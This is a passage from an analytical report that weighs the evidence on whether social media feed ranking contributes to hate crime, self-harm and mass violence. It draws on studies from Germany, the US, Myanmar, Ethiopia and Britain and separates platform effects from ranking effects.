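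Barrett, Jackson and Hendrix (2024), in *'We Want You To Be A Proud Boy'*, reviewed more than 400 studies and concluded that social media can facilitate political violence but is not its sole or even primary cause. They quote the political scientist Thomas Zeitzoff, who says that researchers struggle to separate the effects of social media from those of cable television, poverty and general instability. Zeitzoff accepts that social media has an effect and says the question is how large it is.

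Publication bias could make the effect look larger than it is. Journals prefer striking results, and an economist who tries five instruments may write up only the one that works. The German and American studies do not show how many other approaches the researchers tried. Marginal Revolution quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who found it suspicious that every robustness test in an early draft of the German study had confirmed the result. Journals do sometimes publish papers that find no general effect, as one did with Tähtinen's. Müller and Schwarz also wrote or co-wrote most of the papers described here, so a mistake in their general approach could affect several of them.

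Publication bias is unlikely to explain all of the findings. The Russian team used a different platform, instrument and source of crime data, and also found the effect concentrated where hatred was already strong. It is therefore more credible that some effect exists in such places than that any of the published percentages is accurate.

### Why a platform effect is not a ranking effect

Each of these studies changed or compared something other than ranking:

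| Study | What differed between places or periods |
|---|---|
| Germany, 2015–17 | Facebook use, the number of anti-refugee posts, and outages |
| United States, 2010–17 | Number of Twitter users |
| Russia, 2007–15 | Number of VK users |
| German online hate law | Pressure on platforms to delete hateful posts |
| US Capitol attack | Twitter use |
| Myanmar | Mobile phone coverage |

A platform can increase violence even if its ranking reduces it, and none of these studies can separate the two effects. Suppose a county would have 100 hate crimes a year without Twitter, 130 with a chronological Twitter feed and 125 with a ranked one. A study comparing the ranked platform with no platform would correctly report a 25% increase, even though restoring the chronological feed would add five crimes. If the chronological figure were 105 instead, the study would report the same 25% increase, but ranking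 would account for most of it.

In 2015, the year before Twitter switched to a ranked feed, hate crime in the United States began to rise faster in counties with many Twitter users. Ranking therefore can't have caused the start of that rise. Trump's followers would have received his tweets in a chronological feed anyway. Ranking might have added to the effect in 2016 and 2017, but the election and the start of Trump's presidency might also have contributed.

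Some of the likely mechanisms don't depend on feed ranking. VK's search function, for example, could have helped Russian nationalists find each other. Facebook was already ranking its feed during the period covered by the German study, so ranking may have helped anti-refugee posts reach people who later attacked refugees. But an outage removed the ranked feed, groups and private messages all at once, so the study can't isolate the effect of ranking.

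To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers would need to know when and where each platform changed its algorithm, and how many hateful or violent posts people in each place saw before and after. If a company introduced a change in some regions months before others, researchers could compare hate crime between the two groups while the platform remained available in both. They could also learn from Meta's emergency measures around the 2020 US election if the company released the measures' exact dates and their effects on what people saw in each county.

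A planned trial would be better still. A company could randomly choose half of a country's municipalities and demote hateful posts there for a year. Everyone in a municipality would get the same version, so the trial would include effects that spread between neighbours, which experiments on scattered individuals miss. At the rate of attacks in Germany in 2015–17, each half would normally have about 780 a year. If the attacks were otherwise evenly spread, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 14%. But attacks cluster in certain municipalities, so the trial would need to run for longer or match similar municipalities before assigning them.

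## Evidence on self-harm, suicide and eating disorders

As with hate crime, the best evidence on self-harm and mental illness is about whole platforms. Claims that feeds drive young people to hurt themselves often merge three questions: whether using social media affects mental health, whether seeing posts about self-harm or eating disorders does, and whether ranking makes the effect worse. Large studies have found that using Facebook or Instagram slightly worsens the average user's mental health. Many people say that self-harm posts have hurt them, but it is hard to check whether the posts were the cause. The few studies that varied the feed itself had conflicting results, and they measured general mental health rather than self-harm.

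### Using the platforms

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other American colleges in stages before opening to the public in September 2006. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, treated this rollout as a natural experiment, using about 360,000 student responses to a national health survey. If depression rose by three percentage points at colleges that had just got Facebook, and by one point over the same months at colleges that did not have it yet, their method would estimate Facebook's effect as two points.

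Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. The researchers estimate that this is equivalent to the number of students with depression rising from 25 to 27 in every 100. Depression and anxiety increased most, while the effects on anorexia and bulimia were close to zero. Students whose age, sex and other fixed characteristics made them prone to mental illness suffered most. More of them were diagnosed with depression, went to therapy for it or took antidepressants.

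Ranking is an unlikely explanation, because Facebook had no news feed during the rollout. Braghieri and colleagues think students compared themselves unfavourably with their classmates. The effect was larger among students who lived off campus and so probably missed more of the social life they saw on the site.

The largest experiments on modern platforms are in Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, which came out of Meta's collaboration with academics on the 2020 election. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid a random 27% to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election, and the rest to deactivate for only the first week of that period.

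Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. That is roughly equivalent to four in every 100 people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Facebook effect is about a fifth of what an average psychological treatment achieves. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they tested.

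Leaving Instagram had a larger effect among women aged 18 to 24, 0.111 standard deviations. This fits the common worry about Instagram and young women, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. They also recruited only adults, and in a newspaper article about the results, Allcott and Gentzkow (2025), *Could a social media detox improve our well-being?*, the two lead researchers say they don't know what the effect on minors would be.

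Participants knew they had quit, so their expectations may have influenced their answers, as Meta said of Project Mercury. Paying the control group to quit for a week reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Participants who quit Instagram also put all the time they saved into other apps, and those who quit Facebook put in about three-quarters. The experiments therefore mostly compared using one app with using others, which may have had similar effects.

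Most other research on social media and mood is correlational. Allcott and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis of 226 such studies. When they applied the usual correlational methods to their own data, the results differed from their experimental results in unpredictable directions. This is a reason to give less weight to correlational studies, whichever side cites them.

### Seeing the content

Two surveys found very different proportions of people saying that self-harm content worsened their mood. In *Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, a survey of more than 5,000 people, 35% said that seeing or sharing it worsened their mood, 1.5% said it improved their mood, and just over half said the effect depended on how they felt at the time. In an Australian national survey, *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and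 suicide-related content?*, 63% of the 1,831 people who had seen such content said it worsened their mood and 3% said it improved their mood. The Australian results don't include an "it depends" answer, which may explain much of the gap.

The surveys differ more on behaviour. In the first, about three-quarters of people with a history of self-harm said they had harmed themselves more severely because of what they had seen. In Australia, only 17% of people who had self-harmed said they had ever done so because of such content, although the odds were four times as high for young people as for adults. Respondents to the first survey were an unusual group. About 95% had a history of self-harm, and this content had probably mattered a great deal to many of them, so the Australian figure is a better guide to the wider population.

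Both figures depend on people knowing why they hurt themselves. Someone who was already planning to hurt themselves might look at such posts first and later blame them, while others might not realise that the posts had gradually influenced them.

The most worrying possibility is that people will imitate the self-harm they see in posts. Suicides tend to rise after heavy news coverage of a celebrity's suicide, so guidelines ask journalists to leave out details that others might copy. Some researchers cited in the review *Suicide and self-harm content on Instagram* object that Instagram posts ignore such guidelines. Another, Shanahan, considers the posts mild expressions of distress and warns against too much anxiety about them. According to the review, none of these descriptive studies tested for imitation, which would require following people after they had seen the posts.

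Imitation is harder to study in feeds than in news coverage. When a newspaper story reaches a whole country on one day, researchers can compare deaths before and after it. In personalised feeds, people see different posts on different days, so there is no single date around which to compare deaths. Of the 91 Australians who linked their self-harm to content they had seen, 63 said they had acted in the same or a similar way. This is consistent with imitation, but it relies on the memories of a small number of people.

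There was still little research on self-harm images by early 2019, when the largest platforms were more than a decade old. In *Impact of Web-Based Sharing and Viewing of Self-Harm–Related Videos and Photographs*, Marchant, Hawton and colleagues (2021) searched for studies of young people published since 1991 and found 19, only four of which focused on images.

Some people also get help from this material. According to *The Journey of Engaging With Web-Based Self-Harm and Suicide Content*, people use it to find support from others in the same position, to get immediate help in a crisis and to record their own recovery. Few survey respondents said it improved their mood, but it might help in other ways, such as by persuading someone to call a helpline.

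In *Adolescents' Experiences of Social Media Content Types and Wellbeing*, 27 young people discussed their recommended feeds and described both benefits and risks in every type of content, so a platform may struggle to separate the two. *Blurring the Boundaries*, a study of recovery posts on TikTok, introduces the term "algorithmic linkage" for the connection between recovery content and content that promotes eating disorders. A recommender may show someone both because both hold their attention. Deleting all content about eating disorders would also remove posts that support recovery.

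### A loop between mood and feed

People in distress also seek out content about suicide and self-harm. *The Journey of Engaging* cites research showing that suicide-related internet use is particularly common among young people in psychiatric care, and that people use such content differently depending on how distressed they are. In the Oxford survey of English pupils, those with higher depression scores were more likely to have searched for self-harm content. Recommenders also respond to what users engage with. In a study by Dondzilo and colleagues, described in the review *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, people who engaged more with posts about appearance later received more of them.

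If the posts then make people feel worse, mood and feed could reinforce each other. Some teenagers describe something like this. *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health* reports "Scroll more when depressed" as one theme from its interviews.

A simple model shows what such a loop would look like in data. Suppose a bad event raises someone's distress by 10 points. Half of any extra distress fades each week. For every point of extra distress this week, the feed shows one extra dark video per 100 next week. Each of those videos then adds *c* points to the following week's distress:

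next week's distress = 0.5 × this week's distress + *c* × this week's extra dark videos per 100

| Weeks after the event | Extra distress if the videos do no harm (*c* = 0) | Weak loop (*c* = 0.2) | Strong loop (*c* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| 8 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 6.7 |

A weak loop slows the person's recovery, and a strong one prevents them from ever fully recovering. But distressed people have darker feeds in all three cases, even when the videos do no harm, so a survey that questions everyone only once would find a correlation each time and could not tell the cases apart. *Trajectories of Persistent Exposure to Self-Harm–Encouraging Websites and Subsequent Mental Health Outcomes* (Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and Banyard, 2026) reports that most research on harmful websites has this design. The study instead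 followed young Americans for a year.

Researchers who follow people over time can compare two people who are equally distressed this week but have different feeds. If dark videos worsen distress, the person with the darker feed should on average be more distressed next week. But a continuing cause such as a bereavement could produce the same pattern, by darkening someone's feed this week and their mood the next. Ruling that out requires a change to the feed that doesn't depend on the person's mood.

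### Changing the feed

In 2016, Instagram replaced its chronological feed with a ranked one. Mandile (2025), in *The Dark Side of Social Media*, used repeated Dutch surveys of the same people to compare Instagram users with users of other platforms before and after the change. Teenagers' mental health worsened when Instagram introduced the algorithm. Mandile found signs that the algorithm had encouraged unfavourable comparisons with other people, and ruled out a greater willingness to report mental illness as the explanation.

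Comparing Instagram users with Twitter users comes closer than the college study to isolating the effect of ranking. But Instagram also introduced Stories, its disappearing posts, in 2016, which could have affected its users. Twitter switched to ranking that year too, so if ranking harmed its users as well, the comparison would make Instagram's algorithm look less harmful than it was.

TikTok users in the European Union can turn personalisation off. Masciantonio and Gugushvili (2025), in *What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction*, tested the effect of doing so in a two-week experiment with 612 people. Turning it off reduced problematic use of the app but had no measurable effect on mental health. The experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Assuming two equal groups, a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.23 standard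 deviations, which is nearly four times the effect of leaving Facebook.

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment published by the University of Warwick, used a browser extension to hide toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. The extension hid anything that software predicted at least a third of human raters would call toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. In the control group, half the participants saw everything, and the other half had a similar amount of randomly chosen content hidden. The main analysis covered 664 American adults who used social media mainly on desktop computers.

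The extension cut toxic material from 7.75% of what people saw to 0.05%, and their mental health got worse. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations (95% confidence interval roughly 0.05 to 0.25), and loneliness rose by 0.34. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points compared with the control group. Hiding random content had no effect on symptoms, so gaps in the feed do not seem to have been the cause.

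Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the extension cut people off from arguments that mattered to them and to people they knew. The effect was larger for participants whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary people, as opposed to public figures and organisations. It was much larger for people who mainly used Facebook or X than for those who mainly used Reddit, which is organised around topics more than personal ties. The loneliness result is less certain than the main one because the researchers added the loneliness questions only after the first wave's six-week survey. More than half of the 1,394 people who enrolled are also missing from the main analysis, though dropping out was unrelated to which group they were in.

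This suggests that reducing unpleasant content does not always make users feel better, but it is much weaker evidence about self-harm content. A toxicity filter could miss a gently worded post that encourages someone to starve, because the post may not be rude. The depression questionnaire also omitted the usual question about suicidal thoughts for ethical reasons. The researchers hid posts after the platforms had ranked them, so the experiment tested filtering more than ranking.

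A larger experiment by Stray and colleagues, including three of the four Warwick researchers, tested five algorithms that changed the order of posts. The algorithms did not detectably change well-being, measured with five questions about feeling cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in life. They slightly worsened people's reported experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Only one of the five demoted toxic posts, and people could still find those posts further down the feed. Removing nearly all of them may have had a stronger effect, or the smaller Warwick study may have overestimated the harm.

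### Small averages and severe harm

All these experiments report average effects, which can be small even if a few people are badly affected. An average worsening of 0.06 standard deviations could mean that everyone felt very slightly worse, or that 98% of people felt no different and 2% got worse by three standard deviations. A change that large would take someone from average to among the most distressed people in the population.

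If the severely affected group is even smaller, the harm can't be detected from the average. Suppose a feed harms one person in 1,000 by three standard deviations and doesn't affect anyone else. The average would change by 0.003 standard deviations. The margin of error in the Instagram experiment was about 0.03, ten times as large, so even 15,585 participants would be too few to detect the harm. Small benefits to other people could also offset the harm in the average.

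A small rise in everyone's distress can also matter because it pushes more people into severe distress. If distress follows a bell curve and everyone's rises by 0.06 standard deviations, the share of people above what used to be the top 1% threshold grows from 1% to about 1.17%. Among a million users, about 1,700 more would be in severe distress, although most people in that state do not attempt suicide.

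But these calculations show only that a feed could severely harm a few people and still have a small average effect. Experiments would give the same small or null result if the feed severely harmed nobody, so a null result is not evidence of hidden victims. To find evidence of severe harm, researchers have to look for it directly, by choosing vulnerable people in advance and counting how many become seriously ill. The college study provides part of this evidence, since there were more diagnoses among the students most prone to mental illness, but Facebook had no ranked feed in the period studied. For ranked feeds, much of the direct evidence comes from individual deaths, such as that of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old who died in 2017.

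## Mass violence: Myanmar, Ethiopia and the 2024 riots in Britain

In Myanmar in 2017, Ethiopia in 2020–22 and Britain in 2024, people spread hatred of an ethnic or religious group on social media while others attacked members of that group. Investigators have shown who wrote some of the posts and how slowly the companies removed them. They have much less evidence that ranking gave the posts a larger audience, and nobody has measured how much violence that larger audience caused.

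A hateful post can reach a potential attacker because someone wrote it, other users shared it, moderators left it up, or ranking showed it to people who would otherwise have missed it. Reports on these cases often group all four under "Facebook's role" or "the role of social media", but only the last concerns the feed algorithm.

### Myanmar: who posted, who shared and what stayed up

On 25 August 2017, an armed Rohingya group attacked security posts in Rakhine State, in western Myanmar. The army responded by attacking Rohingya villages across the north of the state. Local civilians joined some of the attacks. According to Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022), security forces killed thousands of people and burned hundreds of villages. More than 700,000 Rohingya, over 80% of those living in northern Rakhine, fled to Bangladesh.

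Much of the hatred on Facebook came from the state. Min Aung Hlaing, the head of the army, had about 1.3 million followers, and a week into the campaign he posted that Myanmar "has no Rohingya race". The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) examined 43 pages active in the second half of 2017. Meta had removed 37 of these for hiding who ran them. The UN investigators found that all 43 belonged to one network with clear ties to the army. Pages shared administrators and internet addresses, and often published the same material within minutes of each other. The investigators counted 10,485 items of hate speech, according to The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024).

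Ordinary users spread such material further. More than 1,000 people shared a post that called a human rights defender a traitor, and some commenters said he should be killed. In September 2017, chain messages warned Buddhists of an imminent attack by Muslims, and Muslims of one by Buddhists. Mobs then attacked Muslim houses, shops and a mosque in two towns. People passed these messages to each other, so a different news feed might not have stopped the warnings from spreading. However, Victoire Rio, a digital-rights researcher, believed the senders had found recipients through religious Facebook groups.

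Facebook's failure to moderate content in Myanmar is well documented. In mid-2014 it had one Burmese-speaking moderator for the country. UN investigators repeatedly reported the post about the human rights defender and called Facebook's response slow and ineffective. In *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) wrote for the company that it had not been doing enough to stop people using the platform to incite offline violence. Facebook itself found only 13% of the hate speech it acted against in Myanmar in the last quarter of 2017, and 63% in the third quarter of 2018. Neither percentage includes hate speech it never acted against.

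### What investigators knew about ranking in Myanmar

In its 2018 report to the Human Rights Council, the UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar called the role of social media "significant" and described Facebook as a useful instrument for people spreading hate. It called for an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to violence, and regretted that the company could not provide country-specific data on hate speech. Chris Sidoti, one of the mission's three members, later told Amnesty that the mission had no information at the time about how the algorithms worked. Its conclusion is therefore about Facebook as a place to publish and share, and provides little evidence about ranking.

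Facebook commissioned its own assessment from BSR, a non-profit consultancy, which consulted about 60 people. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) found that people were using the platform to incite violence, but that the relationship between posts and offline harm was not fully understood. One interviewee said that "Facebook isn't the problem; the context is the problem." BSR recommended that Facebook study how hate speech spread in Myanmar. Human rights experts later criticised the assessment for failing to account for the effects of Facebook's algorithms.

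Amnesty went much further in 2022. It concluded that Facebook's news feed, groups and recommendations had actively spread anti-Rohingya hatred, and that Meta had "substantially contributed" to the abuses. Amnesty based this on 22 interviews, earlier investigations and the internal documents that Frances Haugen had copied. Much of its report concerns the army's propaganda, ignored warnings and poor moderation. Its main evidence about ranking and recommendations comes from several places and years:

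| Evidence | Place and date | What it says about ranking or recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Activists' experience with anti-hate stickers | Myanmar, 2014 | Facebook appeared to count the stickers as engagement and show the hateful posts to more people |
| Internal presentation on extremist groups | Research on German political groups, 2016 | Recommendations accounted for most joins to extremist groups |
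| An aid worker's recollections | Myanmar, 2017 | The most hateful posts and comments seemed the most prominent |
| Internal memo on viral posts | No country given, 2019 | Removing some predictions from the ranking reduced hate and misinformation |
| Internal investigation of a video | Myanmar, 2020 | Over 70% of its views came from automatic recommendations |
| Test by the campaign group Global Witness | Myanmar, 2021 | Facebook recommended pages with pro-army content that broke its rules |

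Only the aid worker's account describes what people saw during the killings. He remembered seeing feeds full of hatred and no calls for calm. He was well placed to notice, since users were sharing a picture of his passport with calls for his death. But a chronological feed might also have been full of hatred, because the army, the government and thousands of angry users were all posting it.

Activists persuaded Facebook to offer stickers with a peaceful message in 2014, and people could place them on hateful posts as a protest. If the algorithm treated each sticker as a sign of interest, every protest would have helped the post to spread. The activists inferred that this happened from what they saw, and Amnesty's account gives no measurements.

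The 2019 memo is stronger evidence because it describes experiments. Facebook ranked posts partly by predicting whether a user would pass them on to others who would engage with them. When staff removed the models that made these predictions, the company's measures of hate and misinformation improved. But the passages Amnesty quotes don't include the size of the improvement or where the experiments took place, and the memo dates from two years after the army's campaign. Its author also wrote "we don't know" what happens when a company makes posts go viral among people who already believe the worst about an ethnic group.

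### A video by a banned monk

The most specific evidence from Myanmar is the 2020 investigation of a video by U Wirathu, a nationalist monk whom Facebook had banned in 2018. Over 70% of the video's views came from "chaining", in which Facebook automatically plays another video after the one a person chose. Facebook's moderation had failed to keep the video off the platform, and its recommendation software was promoting it.

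The 70% figure includes people who might have found the video another way, and it means little without a comparison with other videos. According to the same internal document, chaining accounted for 53% of all the time people in Myanmar spent watching Facebook videos. Of every 100 views of Wirathu's video, 70 came from chaining and 30 from other sources. An average video with 30 views from other sources would have had about 34 from chaining, or about half as many. This comparison is rough because the 70% is a share of views and the 53% is a share of viewing time.

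These findings make it credible that ranking also enlarged the audience for anti-Rohingya posts in 2017, but that is an inference from later years and other places. Amnesty also claims that the algorithms delivered incitement to the people most likely to act on it. Supporting that claim would require evidence about who saw the posts, which the documents Amnesty describes don't provide.

Meta told Amnesty that it had invested significantly in Myanmar in response to the events of 2017. It said it could not discuss the period before those events because of lawsuits, and it declined to respond to the report's specific allegations.

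Between August 2025 and July 2026, Human Rights Myanmar, an advocacy group, collected 232 Facebook posts that it judged serious enough to restrict under international law. More than half targeted the Rohingya. Over half of the 232 disappeared before the group reported them, but more than a third stayed online after it reported them and appealed. The group could not assess how widely Facebook had recommended any of the posts, because platforms disclose too little about their recommendations.

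### Soldiers, civilians and propaganda without an algorithm

Even if ranking spread the posts in 2017, its effect on the killings is uncertain because soldiers carried out most of them. The UN mission found that the troops were under the effective control of a single command. Soldiers ordered to burn a village might have done so regardless of what was in their feeds. Posts could have mattered more to the civilians who joined in, or to a public that might otherwise have objected. Rio points out that opinion in Myanmar overwhelmingly supported the army, which she attributes partly to years of propaganda on Facebook.

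The timing of activity on Facebook also does not establish whether it contributed to the violence. Amnesty cites an analysis in The Guardian that found that interactions with posts in a Facebook group rose 200% on 24 and 25 August 2017, just before the army's campaign. But the armed group's attack happened around the same time and could have prompted both the posts and the army's response.

Amnesty also cites a study of the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, which found 65% to 77% more killings in villages that could receive a radio station broadcasting propaganda against the Tutsi minority. This supports the claim that propaganda can cause mass violence. It also shows that propaganda can be deadly without personalised ranking, because a radio station broadcasts the same programme to everyone. The nearest equivalent for Facebook, Tähtinen's study of phone coverage in Myanmar, found only suggestive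 evidence.

### Ethiopia and the killing of Meareg Amare

Ethiopia's government and forces from the northern region of Tigray fought a two-year war that began in November 2020. Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan, was a professor at Bahir Dar University in the neighbouring Amhara region. His son Abrham says that in October 2021, posts on a Facebook page named after the university's staff showed his father's photograph and accused him of supporting the Tigrayan forces. Gunmen shot Meareg dead outside his home on 3 November.

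Abrham says he reported the posts before his father was killed, and that Facebook told him only after the killing that it would remove one of them. He says another was still online more than a year later. If he is right, Facebook clearly failed to moderate the posts, but it is uncertain whether deleting them when he first reported them would have saved his father. The killers may have seen the posts, heard about them from someone else, or already known who his father was.

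Much less is known about how the posts spread. The page had tens of thousands of followers, so many people could have seen the posts even in a chronological feed. To show that ranking contributed, investigators would need to know how many non-followers Facebook showed them to, and preferably whether the killers were among those people.

Amnesty International's *A death sentence for my father*, a 2023 report on the war, argued that Meta had repeated in Ethiopia many of its failures in Myanmar. According to Addis Standard's *Amnesty International exposes Facebook's role in human rights abuses in Ethiopia*, two of the report's main claims are that Meta's algorithms and business practices may have contributed to the violence, and that the company did too little after repeated warnings from Ethiopian groups. The report also quotes Haugen, who said in 2021 that Facebook was "literally fanning ethnic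 violence" in places like Ethiopia. Haugen had worked on the company's response to misinformation, so her judgement deserves some weight, but it does not measure how far any post spread.

Meta rejected Amnesty's conclusions and said they left out important facts. It said Ethiopia was one of its highest priorities, and it had hired people with local knowledge and improved its ability to find harmful posts in Ethiopian languages. These steps address the criticism of its moderation more directly than the criticism of its ranking.

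Abrham Meareg is suing Meta in Kenya, where contractors moderated Facebook posts from the region. The other petitioners are Fisseha Tekle, a former Amnesty researcher who faced online abuse over his work on Ethiopia, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional research group. They want a $2.4 billion restitution fund for victims of violence incited on Facebook, and they allege that its algorithm "amplified inciteful, hateful, and dangerous content", as allAfrica reported.

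Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power to hear the case. The High Court disagreed in April 2025, according to Amnesty International's *Meta can be sued in Kenya for role in Ethiopia conflict* (2025). Global Freedom of Expression's case summary, *Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others vs Global Witness* (2025), explains that the court would not dismiss allegations about fundamental rights while the facts were in dispute, and sent the case to a bench of several judges. The ruling allowed the claim about the algorithm to proceed but did not decide whether it was true. Conflict of Laws' *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan courts* (2026) described three lawsuits against Meta in Kenya as ongoing.

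### Britain after the Southport murders

On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Within hours, people on X were claiming that he was a Muslim asylum seeker who had arrived by boat, and many repeated a false name for him. Police said the next day that the name was wrong. That evening, a crowd attacked a mosque in Southport. On 1 August, a judge allowed the press to name the attacker, who was born in Cardiff. But the riots grew, and on 4 August crowds attacked hotels housing asylum seekers in Rotherham and Tamworth.

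Those who spread the claims included anonymous accounts, a website posing as a news channel and well-known far-right activists. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism, found that more than 18,000 accounts on X had mentioned the false name over 30,000 times by the following afternoon. It also found that automated features on two platforms had recommended the name. X listed it among topics trending in Britain, and TikTok suggested it to users as something others had searched for. Both features showed the name to people who had not asked about it, but only after many others had posted it or searched for it. The Institute did not measure how many people learned the name only from these features.

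View counts alone are not enough to tell whether a post spread through ranking or sharing. On the night of the murders, Lucy Connolly, a childminder, wrote on X that people could set fire to hotels housing asylum seekers for all she cared. She was later jailed for stirring up racial hatred. According to the Court of Appeal's 2025 judgment, the post had 310,000 views and 940 reposts before she deleted it. Reposts could account for all the views if each brought an average of 330, but many of the people who reposted it may have seen it because of X's ranking.

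In August 2025, Amnesty published its analysis of X's role in the riots. It examined the ranking code that X released in 2023 and argued that the code ranked posts higher if they provoked replies, whatever the posts said, and favoured paying subscribers. Amnesty found no mechanism for assessing whether a post might cause harm until enough users had reported it. It also reported that posts by Tommy Robinson, a far-right activist, received more than 580 million views in the two weeks after the murders. Amnesty says X did not reply to its findings before publication.

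The code shows how false and inflammatory posts could have gained an advantage, but not how large that advantage was. It was more than a year old by the time of the riots, and X had not released the data needed to rerun the feeds of July 2024. There is also no baseline against which to compare Robinson's 580 million views, which include repeat views and views by his own followers. He was on X because the company had restored his account in 2023, a decision about moderation rather than ranking. Elon Musk, X's owner, replied to some of his posts during the riots. Efstratiou and colleagues had found, in data from early 2023, that accounts Musk replied to tended to gain visibility from ranking, so Robinson's plausibly did too.

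In July 2025, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee went further, concluding that social media companies' business models encouraged the spread of dangerous content and had endangered the public after the murders. It also concluded that Britain's Online Safety Act would have made little difference even if fully in force, because much of the misleading material was legal. The committee had questioned the companies and heard from researchers, but it had no experiment or internal data comparing X's feed with an alternative during the riots. The evidence therefore supports its conclusion about incentives better than its conclusion about their effect on public safety.

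The police inspectorate put more emphasis on offline causes. In May 2025 it reported no convincing evidence that any one group had planned the disorder. It thought online influencers and other disaffected people had incited many of those involved, and it listed deprivation, anger about migration policy and falling trust in the police among the underlying causes. Feed ranking could still have contributed, since a false rumour is more dangerous where people are already angry. But these other causes make it harder to say how much smaller the riots would have been with a different feed.

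Some of the organising took place on Telegram, which shows group messages in chronological order. One group circulated a list of immigration lawyers' offices and advice centres as targets for 7 August. Changing the ranking on X would not have removed that list, although some members may have found the group through posts on X.

### The same posts with a different feed

To measure what ranking added in any of these cases, an investigator would have to estimate what would have happened with the same posts and tensions but a different feed. The companies could estimate the effect on exposure from their own records. Suppose a false post had a million views, of which 300,000 came from the author's followers, 300,000 from shares and 400,000 from recommendations. Without recommendations, the post would lose those 400,000 views and perhaps another 100,000 from shares by people who had found it through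 recommendations. But 50,000 of the people it was recommended to might have come across it anyway. That leaves 550,000 views, so recommendations amplified the post by about 82%.

Nobody has published such a calculation for Myanmar, Ethiopia or the British riots. Facebook's 2019 experiments came closest, because they compared feeds with and without one part of the ranking. Even a full calculation would assume that people would have posted the same things under a different system. Rio found that the networks linked to Myanmar's army and the nationalist monks used clickbait headlines and openly asked for likes and shares. If Facebook had not rewarded those tactics, the people running the networks might have written different posts.

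The effect on violence would be harder to estimate, and Britain is probably the best place to try. More than 1,000 people faced charges over the riots. With their consent or a court order, researchers could compare their feeds on X, TikTok and Facebook with those of similar people from the same streets who stayed at home. The researchers would need to allow for the rioters' earlier views, because someone who already hated migrants would have had a different feed before the murders.

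Facebook preserved data from the accounts and pages it removed in Myanmar in 2018, and by August 2020 it had begun giving data to the UN's investigators. If the preserved data show how users came to see each post, investigators could at least estimate how much of the army's audience in 2017 came from recommendations.

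## Individual attacks and deaths examined by inquiries and inquests

An inquest or public inquiry can trace one person's online activity far more closely than anyone has traced that of the crowds in Myanmar or Britain. The inquest into Molly Russell's death produced the clearest evidence that platforms recommended harmful material to someone who had not asked for it. Investigators of the Christchurch, Buffalo and Southport attacks found that the attackers had viewed a great deal of violent or racist material, but much of it came from searches and forums, or from sources that nobody could identify. None of these investigations compared the person with similar people who saw the same material and did not harm themselves or others.

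### What investigators can recover

Investigators can search phones and computers, question friends and relatives, and sometimes order companies to hand over account records. They may learn about a person's searches, likes and followed accounts. To judge the role of ranking, they would also need a record of everything the platform showed the person and whether each post came from a search, a followed account, a friend's message or a recommendation. They seldom get such a record, although TikTok's internal review of the videos it served to Chase Nasca shows that a company can have much of this information.

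The case of Jools Sweeney, a 14-year-old from Gloucestershire who died in April 2022, shows how easily evidence disappears. His inquest lasted less than 30 minutes, and the High Court later ordered a new one in *R (Roome) v Senior Coroner for Gloucestershire* (Warby and Williams, 2026). According to the judgment, a police officer with no training in digital forensics had looked through his phone by hand. TikTok refused to give the officer data without a court order, which she could not get because she was not investigating a serious crime. By the time his mother, Ellen Roome, asked TikTok for access in 2024, the company had deleted some records of his behaviour under its normal retention policy. It still had his logins and a list of videos he had liked.

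The data Roome obtained show about 30 logins a day. Some of the links he opened no longer work, and she believes TikTok removed those videos because they were inappropriate, though creators also delete their own videos. She suspects he was copying a dangerous online challenge. But investigators she hired found that a stranger on Instagram may have taken over his account a week before he died, and they raised the possibility of blackmail. The judges said it was impossible to know yet whether a new inquest would reach a different conclusion.

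Jools' Law, a British law passed in 2026, is meant to make companies keep a child's social media data after the child dies, according to the barristers at Doughty Street Chambers (2026).

### YouTube and the Christchurch attack

On 15 March 2019, a white supremacist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. He told the Royal Commission that investigated the attack that he did not often comment on extreme right-wing sites and that YouTube was "a far more significant source of information and inspiration" (quoted in Lawfare). The commission knew that he had also frequented 4chan and 8chan, two anonymous message boards, but thought the evidence was consistent with his account (passage reproduced in Informed Comment, 2020).

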